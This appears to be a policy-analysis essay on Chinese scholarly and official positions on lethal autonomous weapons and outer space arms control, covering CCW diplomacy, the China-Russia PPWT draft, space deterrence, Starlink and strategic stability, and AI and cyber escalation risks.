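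Mako is much more critical of China's official position, and most of the criticism also applies to Long and Xu. China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions are ripe", which means after states agree on definitions and scope. But China's own narrow criteria help prolong the disagreement over both. China can therefore call for a treaty, wait for a consensus that its own proposals make less likely, and keep building weapons that a human supervises. Mako calls this a comfortable stance with little risk. Rivals who see it have a reason to build more weapons of their own, which then makes China's preparations seem justified.

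The available evidence on the 2026 talks does not support the stronger charge that China was the one blocking them. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes to the expert group's text at the last minute, but did not name them. Løvold blames Russia and the United States for the outcome in November and does not mention China. At the September meeting, China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for further work. Its position was milder than that of Russia, which saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but well short of Austria's demand for a mandate to negotiate.

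"Hedging" fits Long and Xu's stated reasons, though "obstacle" fairly describes the effect if every major power follows the same advice. China's intentions would be easier to judge if it had to decide on a rule against a weapon that the PLA wanted, but under the narrow definition it can largely avoid that decision. The September report may bring the decision closer, because states now have an agreed characterization and China can less easily say that the basic terms are missing.

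### How the advice compares with China's official positions

The scholars followed the government's definition of LAWS, which comes from China's 2018 position paper. In April 2018, China told the CCW that it favoured a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. That position already allowed it to support limits while continuing research, as Long and Xu later recommended.

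China's December 2021 position paper came after their article and covers military AI in general. According to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*, the Chinese envoy Li Song opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" or to undermine other countries' sovereignty. China also wanted all states to comply with humanitarian law and ethical norms. These aims are compatible with the 2020 advice but too general to show where they came from.

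In October 2025, China repeated its support for a binding instrument once conditions were mature. In a working paper dated 27 November, China (2025) calls the CCW the most appropriate forum for LAWS and hopes for substantive progress as soon as possible. It supports a balance between "legitimate military security needs and humanitarian concerns", much as Long and Xu do. The paper doesn't mention civil-military fusion or what China would do if the talks failed, which is unsurprising in a document for foreign diplomats.

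The official wording closest to Xu's came in October 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, gave the UN four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026) also quotes Sun as saying that weapons "must remain under human control" and that all countries have an "inalienable right" to peaceful technology. Differentiated regulation sounds like Xu's discriminating ban, since both treat some weapons more strictly than others. But many other governments' two-tier proposals also sounded like it by 2026, and Sun's speech isn't evidence that anyone in the ministry had read Xu.

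Long and Xu want to protect civilian industry, but China has already accepted foreign inspectors in civilian factories when a treaty required it. The white paper of November 2025, as published by China Daily, reports that China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Inspecting AI companies would be more intrusive and less conclusive, but the chemical precedent makes it harder to argue that civilian industry must be off limits altogether.

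The 2020 article is the latest known statement of Xu's advice on military AI. It predates the large-scale use of drones in Ukraine and the current generation of AI models. Xu may have changed position since then, particularly on whether a recall command is enough to keep a weapon under human control.

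## What does Xu say about outer space and its links with AI and cyber?

Xu's views on outer space are much harder to establish than Xu's views on autonomous weapons. Xu's only known space article is the 2014 study of space deterrence, written with Huang Changyun. Space deterrence can mean threatening a rival's satellites or threatening to punish anyone who attacks one's own. The title links changes in American deterrence to global strategic stability, but it does not show whether Xu and Huang thought those changes were dangerous, which rules they wanted, or what they expected of China.

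In the 2018 article on autonomous weapons, Xu and Ge listed space among the places where an arms race was already under way. That is the only link between space and AI that can be traced to Xu by name, and there is no known statement by Xu on cyber attacks against satellites. Long and Xu's preference for a new CCW protocol doesn't show how Xu links space with AI or cyber either, because governments negotiate about space weapons in other UN bodies.

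Other Chinese scholars have written a good deal on these questions, including the two NUDT researchers who studied Starlink and several contributors to a social science journal at Beihang University in Beijing. Nothing identifies Xu as an author of any of these articles. They are evidence of the wider Chinese debate, but they differ too much for any one of them to represent Xu's own opinion.

### What the law leaves open

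The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and it reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or stop a state from building a ground-based missile that can destroy a satellite. China tested such a missile on one of its own weather satellites in 2007, creating more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. Su (2015), in *Space Arms Control*, considers existing law inadequate to prevent an arms race in space.

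China and Russia proposed a treaty to fill the gap in 2008 and revised it in 2014, the year of Xu's article. Their draft, usually called the PPWT, would have states promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. The United States rejected both versions, partly because they contained no means of verification and did not restrict ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

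The second objection is strong. The draft would forbid a state to attack a satellite with a missile, but not to build, test or stockpile such missiles, which China and Russia have both tested. It would, however, ban the interceptors that the United States wants to put in orbit as part of its Golden Dome missile defence plan. China and Russia, the draft's sponsors, would therefore give up less than the United States, the country they most want to restrain. But the United States has not offered a binding treaty covering both kinds of weapon.

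### Treaties or norms of behaviour

Since 2020 Britain, the United States and their allies have put more effort into voluntary norms of "responsible behaviour". These norms deal with what a state does in space, such as creating debris or approaching another country's satellite without warning, which avoids the problem of defining a space weapon. A satellite with a robotic arm can repair or damage another satellite, so a definition based on hardware would cover either too much or too little.

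Many Chinese writers distrust this approach. *Rules Game and Future Development of the Preventing an Arms Race in Outer Space*, in the Beihang journal, presents the norms as a Western attempt to make rules that harm Chinese and Russian interests, and adds that much of what Western governments call a "space threat" is lawful. That is true, but it is a weak objection to new rules, because arms control usually restricts things that were lawful before, as the China-Russia draft would.

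*Predicaments and Solutions in the Development of International Rules on Outer Space Arms Control* is more accommodating. It starts with a new American space defence strategy, which it blames for raising the risk of an arms race. It objects that space rules are drifting towards "soft law", meaning commitments that nobody can enforce, and that these now compete with treaties and are growing without any order. It proposes putting binding law first and fitting voluntary norms around it, with the UN as the main forum. This leaves room for a norm that prepares the way for a treaty.

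A third article, *Thoughts on the Working Mechanism of Outer Space Arms Control*, focuses more on how China could win support. It accuses the United States of blocking arms control to preserve its hegemony and advises China to build cooperation through agreements and joint initiatives that draw on military, civil and commercial resources.

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia opposed. Such a ban is narrow but far easier to verify than the PPWT, because several countries can track the debris from an explosion in orbit.

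### The case for talking about deterrence

Wang, Zhang and Hu (2026) give the fullest Chinese defence of this resistance in *Reshaping a Balanced Context of Space Arms Control*. They observe that diplomats talk constantly about sustainability and threats in space but seldom about stability and deterrence. Yet the weapon one government calls a threat is often the one its rival relies on to deter an attack. A state can therefore use arms control strategically, by presenting its adversary's deterrent as a danger to the whole world and then asking the world to ban it.

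Wang and colleagues also point out that a space weapon may deter actions outside space. For example, a country with weaker conventional forces might hope that its ability to blind enemy satellites would discourage an attack at sea. If a test ban weakened that ability, the country would want something in return, such as limits on missile defence.

This explains why talks confined to debris and dangerous tests make slow progress. But the argument applies to both sides, since the PPWT also labels one side's military plans a threat, and Washington could equally defend interceptors in orbit as a deterrent. A weapon's value to its owner also doesn't reduce the harm its debris does to countries outside the rivalry.

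*From Space Deterrence to Space Threat* makes a similar argument and suggests that conduct should legally count as a threat only when a state is highly likely to resort to force. This would protect governments from poorly supported accusations, but it would also let a state test and deploy a weapon for years before anyone could properly object. By then, its rivals would probably have built their own.

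Xu and Huang's title mentions both deterrence and strategic stability, the two ideas that Wang and colleagues find missing from the talks. Both groups were writing about the same subject, but it is unknown whether Xu would also have defended anti-satellite weapons as a deterrent.

### Three kinds of stability

Strategists divide strategic stability into three parts.

- **First-strike stability** exists when neither side believes that the other's forces give it a reason to launch a nuclear attack first. It depends on the weapons each side has, not on the politics of the moment.
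- **Crisis stability** exists when two states in a confrontation have no wish to escalate it. Warnings, misunderstandings and the time leaders have to think all matter here.
- **Arms-race stability** exists when neither side feels driven to keep building because the other is doing so.

*Starlink Militarization and Its Impact on Global Strategic Stability*, by the NUDT researchers, treats Starlink as a single system that could carry messages, warn of missile launches and find targets. The article represents thinking at Xu's university, not Xu's own position.

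Their main worry about first strikes involves the missiles that Russia and China move by road so that an enemy can't find them all. They fear that satellites could watch the roads continuously while AI picked out the launchers in the images and fast missiles destroyed them. A country that expected to lose its missiles this way would have a reason to fire early. They also think Starlink could strengthen American missile defence, and cite a computer simulation in which it intercepted more than 350 intercontinental missiles and missed none.

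These claims go well beyond what an internet satellite can do. Starlink satellites have small electric thrusters that change their orbit gradually, so they cannot chase a missile. The researchers also conflate the commercial network with a military version called Starshield and with four missile-tracking satellites that SpaceX agreed to build for the Pentagon under a $149 million contract. Still, a foreign government cannot easily see what each satellite carries, so it may prepare for the worst even if that is technically unlikely.

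Older military satellites were few, expensive and easy to hit. The researchers think this shared weakness helped keep the peace, much as mutual vulnerability did between nuclear powers. They argue that a network of thousands of satellites keeps working after it loses some, so its owner has less to fear from a fight in space and may take more risks in a crisis.

The opposite conclusion is just as plausible. A few fragile satellites are a tempting target at the start of a war, and a rival has much less reason to attack a network that would survive the first strike. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the satellites do. Resilient communications and missile warning give leaders time to find out what is happening, which should calm a crisis. Resilient targeting satellites are more dangerous, because the other side cannot disable them to protect its missiles. When one constellation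 does all three jobs, a rival cannot object to the targeting without also objecting to the communications and missile warning.

This also makes an arms race more likely, because other countries could turn their own civilian constellations to military use. China has begun launching two large networks, Guowang and Qianfan, though it also has commercial reasons for them. A treaty would be hard to write because treaties usually limit offensive weapons and leave defensive ones alone, and the same satellite may serve both purposes.

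### How AI and cyber attacks enter

AI matters most in the minutes after a warning. A large satellite constellation produces far more images than people can examine, so commanders will depend on software to sort them. The NUDT researchers warn of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. If software misidentified an ordinary movement of vehicles as launch preparations, or an enemy fooled it with decoys, a government might retaliate for an attack that never began. The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons does not cover the software leaders would use to find out what is happening.

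Cyber attacks become more attractive as satellite constellations grow. Destroying a thousand satellites with missiles takes roughly a thousand times the effort of destroying one, but a flaw in shared software could let an attacker disable many with little more effort than a single intrusion. Hacking also leaves no debris, though it can still harm bystanders. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used Viasat's KA-SAT satellite. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of some 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

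The PPWT covers such a case poorly. A hack that wrecked a satellite might count as force against a space object, but the Viasat attackers damaged equipment on the ground and left the satellite intact. An operator may also need days to learn whether a fault came from an enemy, a software error or a solar storm, and in a crisis leaders may not wait that long.

Retaliation can spread the conflict further. American officials have said that they may respond outside space to an attack on satellites, and the NUDT researchers complain that Washington has not made clear which attacks would bring which responses. Some ambiguity is normal in deterrence, since with a precise threshold an enemy would know how much it could get away with. But ambiguity is riskier when the first move might be a hack that the attacker considers minor. As SIPRI warned in *寻求太空战略稳定* ("Seeking strategic stability in space",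 2026), a perceived threat to space systems could set off escalation that reaches cyberspace and even nuclear forces.

China has a growing interest in preventing this. The NUDT researchers assume that America's potential adversaries depend far less on satellites than the United States does, so they would lose less in a conflict in orbit. But SIPRI ranks China second only to the United States in both its number of satellites and its reliance on them. SIPRI also sees an opportunity for China and Britain to discuss space risks, although the two governments still use different concepts and terms.
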